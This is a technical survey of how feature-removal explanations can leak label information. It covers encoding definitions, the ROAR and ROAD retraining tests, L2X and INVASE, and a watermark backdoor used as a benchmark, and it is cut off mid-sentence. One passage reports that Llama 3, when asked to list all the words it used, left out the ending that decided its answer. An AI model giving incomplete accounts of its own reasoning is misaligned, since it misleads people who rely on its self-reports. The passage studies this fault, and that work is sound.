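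### The definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding as a statistical dependence. Let r be a removal pattern, and let K be the set of features that r keeps. In the notation used here, a removal rule encodes if, for some pattern r and some kept values that occur together with positive probability,

P(Y = y | X_K = x_K, R = r) ≠ P(Y = y | X_K = x_K).

The left side is the probability of the label given the kept values and that the rule chose pattern r. The right side is the probability of the label given the kept values alone, averaged over all inputs that share those values, whichever pattern the rule would choose for them. In the pneumonia example, for a height of 172 cm, the left side is high, while the right side is roughly the overall rate of pneumonia.

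They prove that encoding requires two conditions to hold together:

- The kept values do not determine whether the rule would choose this pattern.
- Given the kept values, the label has a different distribution when the rule chooses this pattern than when it chooses another.

A rule that always keeps the same features fails the first condition, so it cannot encode. When a rule does not encode, knowing which features were kept does not help predict the label beyond what the kept values already provide. Puli and colleagues call such explanations "what you see is what you get".

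The label Y can come from the data or from a model. To explain a model, one draws Y from the model's output probabilities instead of using the recorded answer. The definition stays the same. For the film-review classifier, an encoding rule would then be one whose choice of which words to keep gives information about the classifier's label beyond what the words themselves give.

### MAR rules cannot encode

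Rubin's classes and the definition of encoding come from separate literatures, and no published theorem appears to connect them, but the connection follows from the definitions in a few steps. Let r be any pattern that keeps the features K.

1. The rule does not use the label, or anything else that is informative about the label beyond x. Therefore P(R = r | X = x, Y = y) = P(R = r | X = x).
2. The rule is MAR, so this probability depends only on the kept values. Call it g(x_K).
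3. Averaging over the hidden values gives P(R = r | X_K = x_K, Y = y) = g(x_K), because g is the same for all of them.
4. The result does not contain y. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = y | X_K = x_K, R = r) = P(Y = y | X_K = x_K), which means that the rule does not encode.

For deterministic rules, the conclusion also follows from the two conditions of Puli and colleagues. If such a rule is MAR, the kept values determine whether it selects the pattern, so the first condition fails.

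The coin-toss example in the previous subsection shows that Step 1 is essential. A selector trained on labelled examples still satisfies this step on new inputs, because its choices are then a function of x alone.

The converse is false, since an MNAR rule may depend on removed values that are unrelated to the label. Puli and colleagues construct a case with four features. The label affects either x₁ or x₂, x₃ indicates which of them it affects, and x₄ is random noise. One rule keeps x₁ if x₄ is positive and x₂ otherwise. The rule is MNAR because the pattern depends on x₄, which is always removed. But x₄ is independent of the label and of the other features, so the pattern provides no information about the label beyond what the kept value provides.

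Showing that a rule is MAR and does not use the label therefore rules out encoding, with no need to estimate any probabilities. If the rule is MNAR, encoding is possible, and whether it occurs depends on how the removed values are related to the label.

### An example with three coins

Puli and colleagues also use an example small enough to work out every probability by hand. Let a, b and c be independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y copies a with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value with probability 0.1. If c = 0, it copies b in the same way. The removal rule keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and always removes c.

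Suppose the rule has kept a, and a = 1. Half of all inputs with a = 1 also have c = 1, and for these y = 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half y depends on b, so the probability is 0.5. The value alone therefore gives

P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

But the rule keeps a only when c = 1, so anyone who takes the selection into account can raise the estimate to 0.9.

| Information available | P(y = 1) |
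|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| The rule kept a, but not the value of a | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the rule kept a | 0.9 |
| All three coins, with a = 1 and c = 1 | 0.9 |

The rule encodes because 0.9 differs from 0.7. The kept coin predicts the label as well as the full input does, so someone might conclude that c is irrelevant, although c determines which coin matters.

In the second row, the removal pattern alone gives no information about the label, so an experimenter who checked for encoding by trying to predict labels from removal patterns would find nothing wrong. This check can only catch cruder failures, where the pattern alone predicts the label. For example, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that masks without any pixel values were enough to classify small photographs with almost 80% accuracy.

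The remedy is to keep c as well. The rule then keeps a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0. The pattern now depends only on c, which is always visible, so the rule is MAR and cannot encode. The kept values alone predict the label correctly 90% of the time. A procedure that reveals one coin at a time would produce this rule by turning over c first and then the coin that c indicates. This solution is not possible if only one coin can be kept. Always keeping a, for instance, avoids encoding but predicts the label correctly only 70% of the time.

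### Forms of encoding

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three forms of encoding that earlier researchers had described informally.

In **position-based encoding**, the location of the kept part stands for the label, as height and hair colour do in the pneumonia example. Puli and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which trained explanation methods selected a single black background pixel. The pixel's colour gives almost no information about the digit, but its position predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy.

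In **prediction-based encoding**, a method first works out the answer from the full input and then keeps the part that most strongly suggests that answer. Suppose the input is either "My day was terrible, but the movie was good" or "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", with equal probability. In the positive review, the method keeps "good". In the negative one, it keeps "terrible", which usually signals a bad review more strongly than "not great" does. Both reviews have "terrible" as the fourth word, so its presence leaves the sentiment at fifty-fifty. But the method selects "terrible" only in the negative review, so the selection makes it certain that the review is negative, even though the word describes the reviewer's day.

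In **marginal encoding**, an omitted feature determines which other features matter, as coin c does. Puli and colleagues call this feature a control flow input. They give the example of predicting mortality among patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, an image of the heart is informative, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation containing only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

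Marginal encoding can occur when a language model explains its own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for a film. Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words the model had used to decide. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending swapped the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, which determined which adjective applied. Asking a model to list everything it used is therefore not a reliable safeguard, although the figure does not indicate how often encoding occurs with ordinary reviews, because the researchers built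 these reviews around a control flow input.

Puli and colleagues also prove that explanations based on attention weights can encode. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to a network's internal calculations. They construct a model that predicts the label as well as possible and puts its highest attention weight on x₁ or x₂, depending on x₃. An explanation that keeps only the part with the highest weight therefore depends on x₃ but never includes it.

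### How training can favour encoding

The explanation methods L2X and INVASE train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector chooses which features to keep and which to set to zero, and the predictor estimates the label from the result. Training rewards accurate predictions from few features. According to Covert and colleagues, a predictor trained with missing features learns the correct conditional probabilities if the masks are independent of the input. In INVASE, the masks depend on the input because the selector computes them from it.

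*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates the consequence with ice cream sales. Sales occur exactly when the temperature is at least 25°C, so a correct explanation should include the temperature every day. But the two networks can do better on their training objective if the selector removes the temperature on hot days and keeps it on cold ones. The predictor learns that a zero means "hot", so its predictions remain perfect while the selector keeps fewer features.

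They prove that this can happen whenever the label depends on a feature only through the range its value falls in. They call such a feature a switch. The training loss is the prediction error plus a penalty λ for every kept feature. Removing the switch whenever it falls in one particular range leaves the error unchanged, because its absence identifies the range, and lowers the average penalty by λ times the probability of that range. The intended solution therefore never has the lowest loss. The networks can omit the switch at least as often as it falls in its most common range, which is half the time if the switch is symmetric around zero and only its sign matters.

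The theorem shows that encoding lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. Ellinson and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial data in which the sign of one of eleven features, the switch, determined which of the others affected the label. With uncorrelated features, L2X identified the switch as important for 58% of inputs and INVASE for 55%, close to the predicted 50%. REAL-X, which trains the predictor beforehand on random masks, identified it for every input. As the researchers increased the correlation between features, INVASE's figure varied erratically from 6% to 84%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

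Senetaire and colleagues designed a visual test for the same fault. They placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of a garment, in random order, and used the digit as the label. Pixels from the garment cannot help identify the digit, so a selector that keeps them while the predictor stays accurate is probably passing information through the mask. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, it kept fewer from the garment if the researchers filled the gaps with varied draws from a generative model than if they used zeros.

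Ellinson and colleagues also avoid zeros. They use a form of marginal replacement, so no fixed value marks a gap for the predictor. Their method identified the switch for more than 99% of inputs at every level of correlation. They say conditional replacement would make leakage impossible, because the filled-in inputs would have the same distribution as real ones.

This guarantee holds if the rule is MAR, because the hidden values then have the same distribution, given the visible ones, in every pattern. It does not hold for MNAR rules in general. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coins, and let the label equal x₂. Suppose a rule always removes x₂ and also removes x₁ whenever the two differ. Because the coins are independent, the correct conditional replacement for each removed value is a fresh toss. The filled-in x₁ then equals 1 with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ if x₂ = 1, and with probability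 ¼ if x₂ = 0. A predictor can therefore guess the label from the filled-in x₁ with 75% accuracy, even though the real x₁ is unrelated to the label. The proof in *Hide&Seek* misses such cases because it treats the set of kept features as fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that this set depends on the data and that the dependence invalidates a similar guarantee for another kind of synthetic replacement.

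### Explanations that use the label

Many attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain one class at a time. For a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, they can score each word of the medical notes as evidence for readmission or as evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent. A researcher testing such a method must choose which class to explain for each input. If they choose the true label, the removal rule depends on the answer.

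Jethani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hospital discharge summary that contains the phrase "denies chest pain". Given the full summary, the patient's chance of readmission might be 55%. If the patient was in fact readmitted, an explanation of the true label gives "denies" a low score because the word is evidence against readmission. Removing it makes the patient seem to have chest pain, and the apparent chance of readmission might rise to 80%. These figures are hypothetical. Jethani and colleagues also prove three lemmas about when the effect can occur.

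**A rule that uses the true label to select features can make a subset predict better than the full set.** In the proof, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label equals 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. The rule keeps x₁ if it supports the true label and otherwise keeps the uninformative x₂. If x₁ = 0.1 and the label is 1, the full input gives this label a probability of 0.3, and hiding x₁ raises it to 0.5. Hiding contrary evidence this way raises the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) from −0.65 to −0.55.

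Puli and colleagues leave extending their definition to label-dependent rules for future work, but applying it here shows that this rule also encodes. The rule keeps an x₁ of 0.9 only when the label is 1, so knowing that this value was kept raises the probability of label 1 from 0.7, based on the value alone, to 1.

If a method computes the explanation from x alone, the kept values and the removal pattern are both functions of x, so on average they cannot contain more information about the label than x does. This limit also applies to encoding rules. In the three-coin example, the kept coin and the selection together reach 0.9, the same as the full input, and no rule based on the coins alone could do better.

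**Explaining the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for particular inputs.** The predicted class is a function of x, so the limit holds on average, but individual inputs can exceed it. The proof uses two binary features and three classes, and the model always predicts class 1. The rule keeps x₁ if x₁ = 1 and otherwise keeps x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Share of inputs | Feature kept | P(class 1), full input | P(class 1), kept value |
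|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | x₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 40% | x₁ | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The kept value overstates the probability for half of the inputs. This result is weaker than it may seem, because hiding any informative feature overstates the probability for some inputs and understates it for others. A rule that always kept x₁ would also give 0.75 for the input (1, 1). The last row is more troubling because the rule keeps x₂ only when x₁ = 0, so a reader who accounted for the selection would lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5.

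In practice, class-dependent methods tend to hide evidence against the class they explain. Jethani and colleagues describe a doctor who is short of time and reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model estimates a 52% risk of death, highlights chosen to explain that outcome may leave out almost all the evidence for survival, although the two outcomes are nearly equally likely.

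### Results on clinical data

Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on three medical tasks: detecting an abnormality of the heart's electrical conduction in 21,430 electrocardiograms, grading eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge summaries. They compared these methods with three others that they call distribution-aware. The distribution-aware methods compute the explanation without the label and favour features that keep all the class probabilities close to those from the full input.

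Each explanation was tested by keeping a growing percentage of its highest-scoring features and measuring the log-likelihood of the true label. The log-likelihood came from a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs, so that the model could not adapt to the masking patterns of any particular explanation method.

When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full input, on all three datasets. This does not prove leakage, since the evaluation model might be more accurate with fewer features. For comparison, the distribution-aware methods cannot in theory score higher than the full input, so any excess must come from errors in the evaluation model. Two of them, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, did exceed it slightly, on one dataset each, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues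 conclude that leakage was the main cause of the class-dependent methods' higher scores.

They then had the class-dependent methods explain the predicted class instead. The table gives the best result of each kind, measured by log-likelihood averaged over all percentages of kept features. Values closer to zero are better, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best class-dependent method |
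|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | REAL-X: −0.068 (−0.075 to −0.064) | Grad-CAM: −0.069 (−0.076 to −0.064) |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL: −1.400 (−1.419 to −1.386) | Integrated Gradients: −1.443 (−1.461 to −1.422) |
| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL: −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) | SHAP-S: −0.614 (−0.618 to −0.607) |

The best methods differ clearly only on the retinal photographs. Even there, the choice of method mattered more than the category, since REAL-X scored −1.879, worse than six of the seven class-dependent methods. Jethani and colleagues therefore recommend distribution-aware methods over explanations of the true label, but express no general preference between distribution-aware methods and explanations of the predicted class.

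They also defend class-dependent methods for questions about a single outcome, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing. A researcher would explain the same class for every molecule, so the choice of class would reveal nothing about any of them. Because the removal rule would then depend only on the molecule, the kept parts could not outperform the full input on average, but encoding would still be possible.

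## Retraining the model after removal

Jethani and colleagues scored explanations on clinical data by training one extra model on randomly masked inputs. An older approach, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), trains a new model for every explanation method, on inputs that lack the parts the method selected. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and many researchers adopted it to compare attribution methods for images.

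### How Remove and Retrain works

The test has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the modified training images, starting from random weights.
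5. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the final accuracy, the better the attribution method, since a large drop suggests that the method found the pixels that carried the information.

Retraining was meant to solve the problem of off-distribution inputs. A photograph with most of its pixels painted over is unlike ordinary training data, so a fixed classifier may fail on it regardless of what the missing pixels showed. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by removing a random 90% of the pixels from each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original classifier could not use it.

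They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets. The three basic methods were gradients (how fast the output changes with each pixel), integrated gradients (the same quantity averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one) and guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation. With retraining, all three did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every percentage of pixels removed. They also did no better than an edge detector that had no access to the classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help. Only two groups of methods did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

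### A different question

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new classifier replaces f, so the original model affects the result only through the choice of which pixels to remove. ROAR therefore estimates how well a model of the same kind can predict the label from the remaining pixels, which is closer to the best prediction of the label than to the original model's output. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed.

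Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how much retraining matters. Each record had 16 features, four of which depended on the label. The researchers removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A fixed linear model lost accuracy quickly, but retrained models lost none until removal reached the informative features. The researchers took this as evidence that a useless ranking can score well in a test without retraining.

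The formula for the data suggests another interpretation. All 16 features contained the same large noise term, and a least-squares model will generally put some weight on the uninformative features to cancel that noise. The fixed model therefore did depend on them, and its early loss of accuracy correctly reflected that dependence. The retrained models did not need these features because the four informative ones were enough to cancel the noise.

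### What a model learns from filled gaps

Statisticians have studied the same situation, in which a model trains on data with filled gaps and then predicts from new data with similar gaps. Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. A feature x is uniform between 0 and 1, the label is x² plus noise, and x is missing for a random half of the records. If a model trained on complete data receives the mean, ½, in place of a missing x, it predicts ¼. The best prediction is ⅓, the average of x². A flexible model trained on mean-filled data can learn to output ⅓ when x is exactly ½, because a real x almost never takes that value.

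In general, the best prediction from incomplete data is

E[Y | X_K = x_K, R = r],

where K is the set of features that pattern r keeps. This prediction can use the pattern as well as the kept values. Josse and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible learner converges to it as the amount of constant-filled data grows. Their proof covers one incomplete feature whose absence depends only on the other features, which is a MAR mechanism. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, extend the analysis to data that are not MAR. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, allow any number of incomplete features, any missingness mechanism and almost any smooth formula that computes the fill from the visible values.

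With two continuous features, complete records spread over a plane. When the second feature is missing and is filled in as a function of the first, the resulting records lie on a curve. Records missing the first feature lie on another curve. The two curves normally cross only at isolated points, so the position of a filled record almost always identifies which feature was missing. The model can then apply the right formula for each pattern of missing features, although this may require a discontinuous function that is hard to learn from limited data.

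This is an advantage for prediction. Josse and colleagues mention that some measurements are impractical for patients in a critical condition, so a missing value can itself be a warning sign. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that filled values should be as conspicuous as possible for prediction, whereas estimating a population's characteristics requires values close to the truth.

ROAR should measure only the information in the remaining pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the new classifier can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, which is a fault in this test. When a rule removes the highest-scoring pixels, they are usually missing not at random (MNAR), so their positions can encode the label.

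This also makes the comparison with random removal unfair. Random removal is MCAR, so its patterns contain no information about the label. The retrained classifier gets extra information from the removal pattern only when an attribution method chooses the pixels. An attribution method can therefore do worse than random in ROAR even if the pixels it removes are more informative.

### Separating the pixels from the pattern

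Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, expressed this problem as an equation. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let x̃ be the filled image, R the removal pattern and Y the label. The information that x̃ and R together provide about Y can be added up in either order:

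I(x̃, R; Y) = I(R; Y) + I(x̃; Y | R)

I(x̃, R; Y) = I(x̃; Y) + I(R; Y | x̃)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

I(x̃; Y) = I(x̃; Y | R) + I(R; Y) − I(R; Y | x̃).

The left side is the outcome, the information available to the retrained classifier, which limits its accuracy. The terms on the right are the feature information, the mask information and the "mitigator", which is the information the mask still adds once the filled image is known. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the mask adds nothing further, so the mitigator is zero and offsets none of the mask information.

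Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Suppose both positions are equally likely, the background is the same everywhere, and a perfect attribution method removes the half that contains the object.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
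| Black, a colour absent from the background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Seamless background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

With the black fill, the new classifier can classify each image by which side is black. Its accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives a perfect explanation the worst possible score. With the seamless fill, accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

The term "feature information" can mislead, however, because it measures what the image adds once the pattern is known. In the three-coin example, the pattern alone gives no information about the label, so the mask information is zero. If the fill shows which coin the rule kept, the equation counts all 0.53 bits as feature information, although the value of the kept coin alone provides only 0.12 bits. The equation isolates only patterns that predict the label by themselves, not those that do so only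 in combination with the kept values.

### Filling pixels less visibly

Rong and colleagues studied the problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with eight attribution methods. A classifier given only the removal patterns reached the accuracy of almost 80% mentioned earlier, compared with 85% for one given full images. A small network could also identify pixels filled with a fixed value almost without error, so the mitigator was close to zero.

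Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. The values of adjacent missing pixels depend on each other, so the program solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1), since a model might otherwise learn to recognise exact averages.

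They checked whether the new fill made the evaluation more consistent. A good method causes a large drop in accuracy when the most important pixels are removed first, and a small drop when the least important are removed first. With the fixed fill, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in the first test and the best in the second. The table shows the rank correlation between evaluations for all eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

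| Evaluations compared | Fixed fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method RemOve And Debias (ROAD). Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. They report this as 0.9% of ROAR's running time in their table but 0.7% in their text.

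The higher correlations show that the fixed fill had been distorting the rankings, but two evaluations can also agree because they share a bias. Rong and colleagues do not think perfect agreement is necessarily desirable, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

### Does a less visible fill remove the leakage?

A less visible fill changes what the retrained classifier can learn, but it doesn't change the removal rule. Whether the leakage disappears depends on both the fill and the rule.

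The result of Le Morvan and colleagues suggests that if the fill is a fixed function of the visible values, a sufficiently flexible model with enough data can almost always recover which values were removed, however plausible the filled values look. The theorem assumes continuous features and unlimited data, so it does not predict how much a particular image classifier will recover. But it means that a small network's failure to find the filled pixels is weak evidence that a larger one would fail too.

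The theorem does not cover filling removed values with random noise, which can make the removal pattern unrecoverable. However, the classifier then cannot distinguish real values from replacements, so it has less information about the label. Suppose a coin toss always equals the label, and the experimenter replaces it with a fresh toss in a random half of the records. A model that can detect the replacements predicts the label with certainty in half the records and at chance in the rest, while a model that cannot detect them predicts with 75% confidence in every record. Both are right in 75% of cases, but the second has only 0.19 bits of information about the label instead of 0.5, even though this MCAR rule leaks nothing.

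A test can also be invalid when the removal pattern is unrecoverable. In the earlier example of two independent coins, replacing removed values with fresh tosses makes the filled record independent of the pattern, so no detector could do better than guessing which values were removed. Yet the filled x₁ still predicts the label with 75% accuracy, because the rule keeps x₁ only when it agrees with the label.

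Rong and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the filled image and the pattern must also be independent within each class. The two-coin example violates this condition, and their detector did not test for it. They also evaluated the detector on randomly chosen pixels, whereas attribution methods produce structured patterns that may be easier to recognise.

A less visible fill can therefore remove the leakage that depends on recognising the gaps. A MAR rule that doesn't depend on the label avoids encoding altogether, whatever the fill. If the rule has to be MNAR, another option is to train the evaluator on random masks, so that it can't learn what a particular method's patterns mean.

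### The shape of the removed area

ROAR scores can also mislead for reasons other than leakage through the pattern. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Both rules are MCAR and use no information about the model, but the retrained classifiers' accuracies differed greatly.

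| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a classifier can make up for scattered gaps but not for the loss of a whole region. An attribution method can therefore beat the usual random baseline just by producing compact patches.

Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. The blurring used neither the image nor the model, so it could not add information about how the model works. They made 81 comparisons with each of two kinds of filter, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal percentages. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 74 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other, and the average ROAD score in 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small, but their consistency shows that ROAD's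 less visible fill does not correct this bias.

Across the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Smoothness may help explain the original ranking, in which SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the two successful approaches. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels.

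### Features with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues identify another fault in ROAR, which they call the "Sign issue". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. These pixels count as evidence against the predicted class, but they can still help a new classifier recognise it.

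Part of an object can receive a negative attribution even if it supports the correct class. Suppose a classifier is undecided between "kite" and "eagle", and a wing shape adds 1 to its internal score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "eagle". The probability of "kite" then falls from 50% to 27%, so the wing receives a negative attribution for "kite". ROAR leaves the wing in the image, and the retrained classifier can learn to use it.

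Cai and colleagues propose two main remedies. The first ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. The second keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so a good method should preserve accuracy. To save time, they also briefly fine-tune the original model instead of fully retraining it. The version that needs the least computation fine-tunes only the final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, it is 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model under study, because the earlier layers do not change.

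On three small image datasets, they reproduced ROAR's finding that basic attribution methods do worse than random when 90% of the pixels are removed. When they kept the highest-scoring pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently came first. They regard this as a sign that the new tests work, because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support than the other methods they compared. This reasoning is partly circular, since a benchmark is supposed to test such expectations. In their own larger experiment on ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on one architecture but hardly better than random on another.

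The original ROAR experiments offer some independent support. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic methods' scores, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, the methods did slightly better than random instead of worse. The sign issue can therefore account for some of the poor results, but correcting it brought only a small improvement.

Neither remedy prevents the removal pattern from encoding the label. Cai and colleagues prefer to fill gaps with the same baseline value as the attribution method, and they criticise ROAD for separating the two. But a fixed baseline is easy to recognise. Encoding also makes an explanation look better in a test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels, whereas in ROAR it makes an explanation look worse. A method could receive an excellent score by keeping one black background pixel whose position signals the digit.

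### Shifting images and planting a known cause

Two other proposals move further away from removing pixels and retraining on the result. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object that ROAR either keeps a pixel or removes it entirely, so it ignores differences among the scores of the pixels it removes. Suppose two classes differ in only two pixels, by 1 in the first and by 2 in the second. One method scores these pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. The classes become indistinguishable only when both pixels are gone, so ROAR rates the two methods equally, although only the first method's scores are proportional to the differences.

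GOAR treats the attribution scores as a direction and shifts the whole image the opposite way in small steps. Because the shifted image may look unnatural, a diffusion model, which turns noisy images into realistic ones, adds slight noise and then removes it. The researchers retrain a classifier at each step and count the images it has misclassified at least once.

Park and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into an attribution known to be correct. GOAR's scores worsened as the noise increased, while ROAR's and ROAD's did not change. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method again did worse than random. The retrained classifiers had learned to recognise traces of the subtracted scores, which suggests that leakage can occur even without a removal pattern. The result therefore depends on how well the diffusion model erases these traces, and Park and colleagues warn that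 it may not remove coarse, low-frequency ones. They also accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank individual pixels.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, reject retraining after removal because it changes the model that the attribution method was supposed to explain. Instead, they plant a known cause, called a backdoor, in the model. They add a watermark to some training images, relabel those images as a chosen target class, and train the model until it reliably predicts that class when the watermark is present.

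They then use the attribution method to explain why a watermarked image received the target label, and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean version of the image. If the method has found the watermark, the model should stop predicting the target label. They also measure directly how much of the watermark the method located.

The replacement values here come from a real image that matches the rest of the picture, so the input changes very little, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some distribution shift remains. This reduces the risk of missingness bias, in which the replacement values themselves shift a fixed model's predictions. Yang and colleagues also argue that the pattern of restored pixels leaks almost nothing about the target class, because those pixels come from an image of another class. The fixed model also cannot learn to associate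 these patterns with classes, because it never trains on the restored images.

This test is narrower, however, because it only shows whether an explanation method can find a planted watermark in a model altered to depend on it. Ordinary evidence may be redundant or spread across many parts of an image, so a method that reliably finds watermarks could still miss it.

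## Scoring explanations with a model trained on random masks

A classifier retrained on an explanation method's removal patterns can learn to predict the label from which features were removed. L2X and INVASE have this weakness because they train a predictor together with the selector that chooses which features to keep. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading this can be and proposes an evaluator trained only on random masks.

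### One pixel per digit

*Learning to Explain* (2018), which introduced L2X, set out to select the features that share the most information with a model's output. For each input x, the selector produces a mask s that keeps at most k features. The selector and the predictor q together maximise

E[log q(y | x ⊙ s)].

INVASE has no fixed k and subtracts a penalty for every feature it keeps. Senetaire and colleagues show that the L2X objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of a statistical model that imputes zeros. According to Covert and colleagues, the L2X objective can be interpreted in terms of information only if the predictor's output equals the probability of the label given the kept values. Joint training does not ensure that the two are equal.

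Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to keep one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the full images.

They prove that the training objective favours this. Suppose the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every kept feature carries a penalty. The best solution then keeps at most one feature per input. The proof is based on the number of available masks. With D features, D + 1 masks keep one feature or none, which is 785 for these images, and ten digits need only ten of them. The selector can identify the digit from the full image and keep a pixel whose position stands for that digit. If the label is uncertain, the position can stand for a probability instead. Keeping up to two pixels allows 307,721 masks.

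A second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter, like coin c in the three-coin example. Suppose the label follows a decision tree in which every leaf uses a different set of features. One selector keeps all the features on an input's path through the tree, and another keeps only those at the leaf. The predictor can do equally well with either, because the set of leaf features identifies the leaf. The second selector has a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

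On three artificial datasets with one such feature, L2X kept the feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE kept it for 38% to 47%, whereas the lemma predicts 0%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to values of k in L2X that were large enough to leave room for the feature.

### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

The evaluator, EVAL-X, is a separate network. For every training example, the program hides each feature behind a mask token independently with probability one half, and trains the network to predict the label from the remaining features. To score an explanation, the experimenter gives the trained network only the features that the explanation kept.

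Random masks matter for the following reason. Let r be a pattern that keeps the features K.

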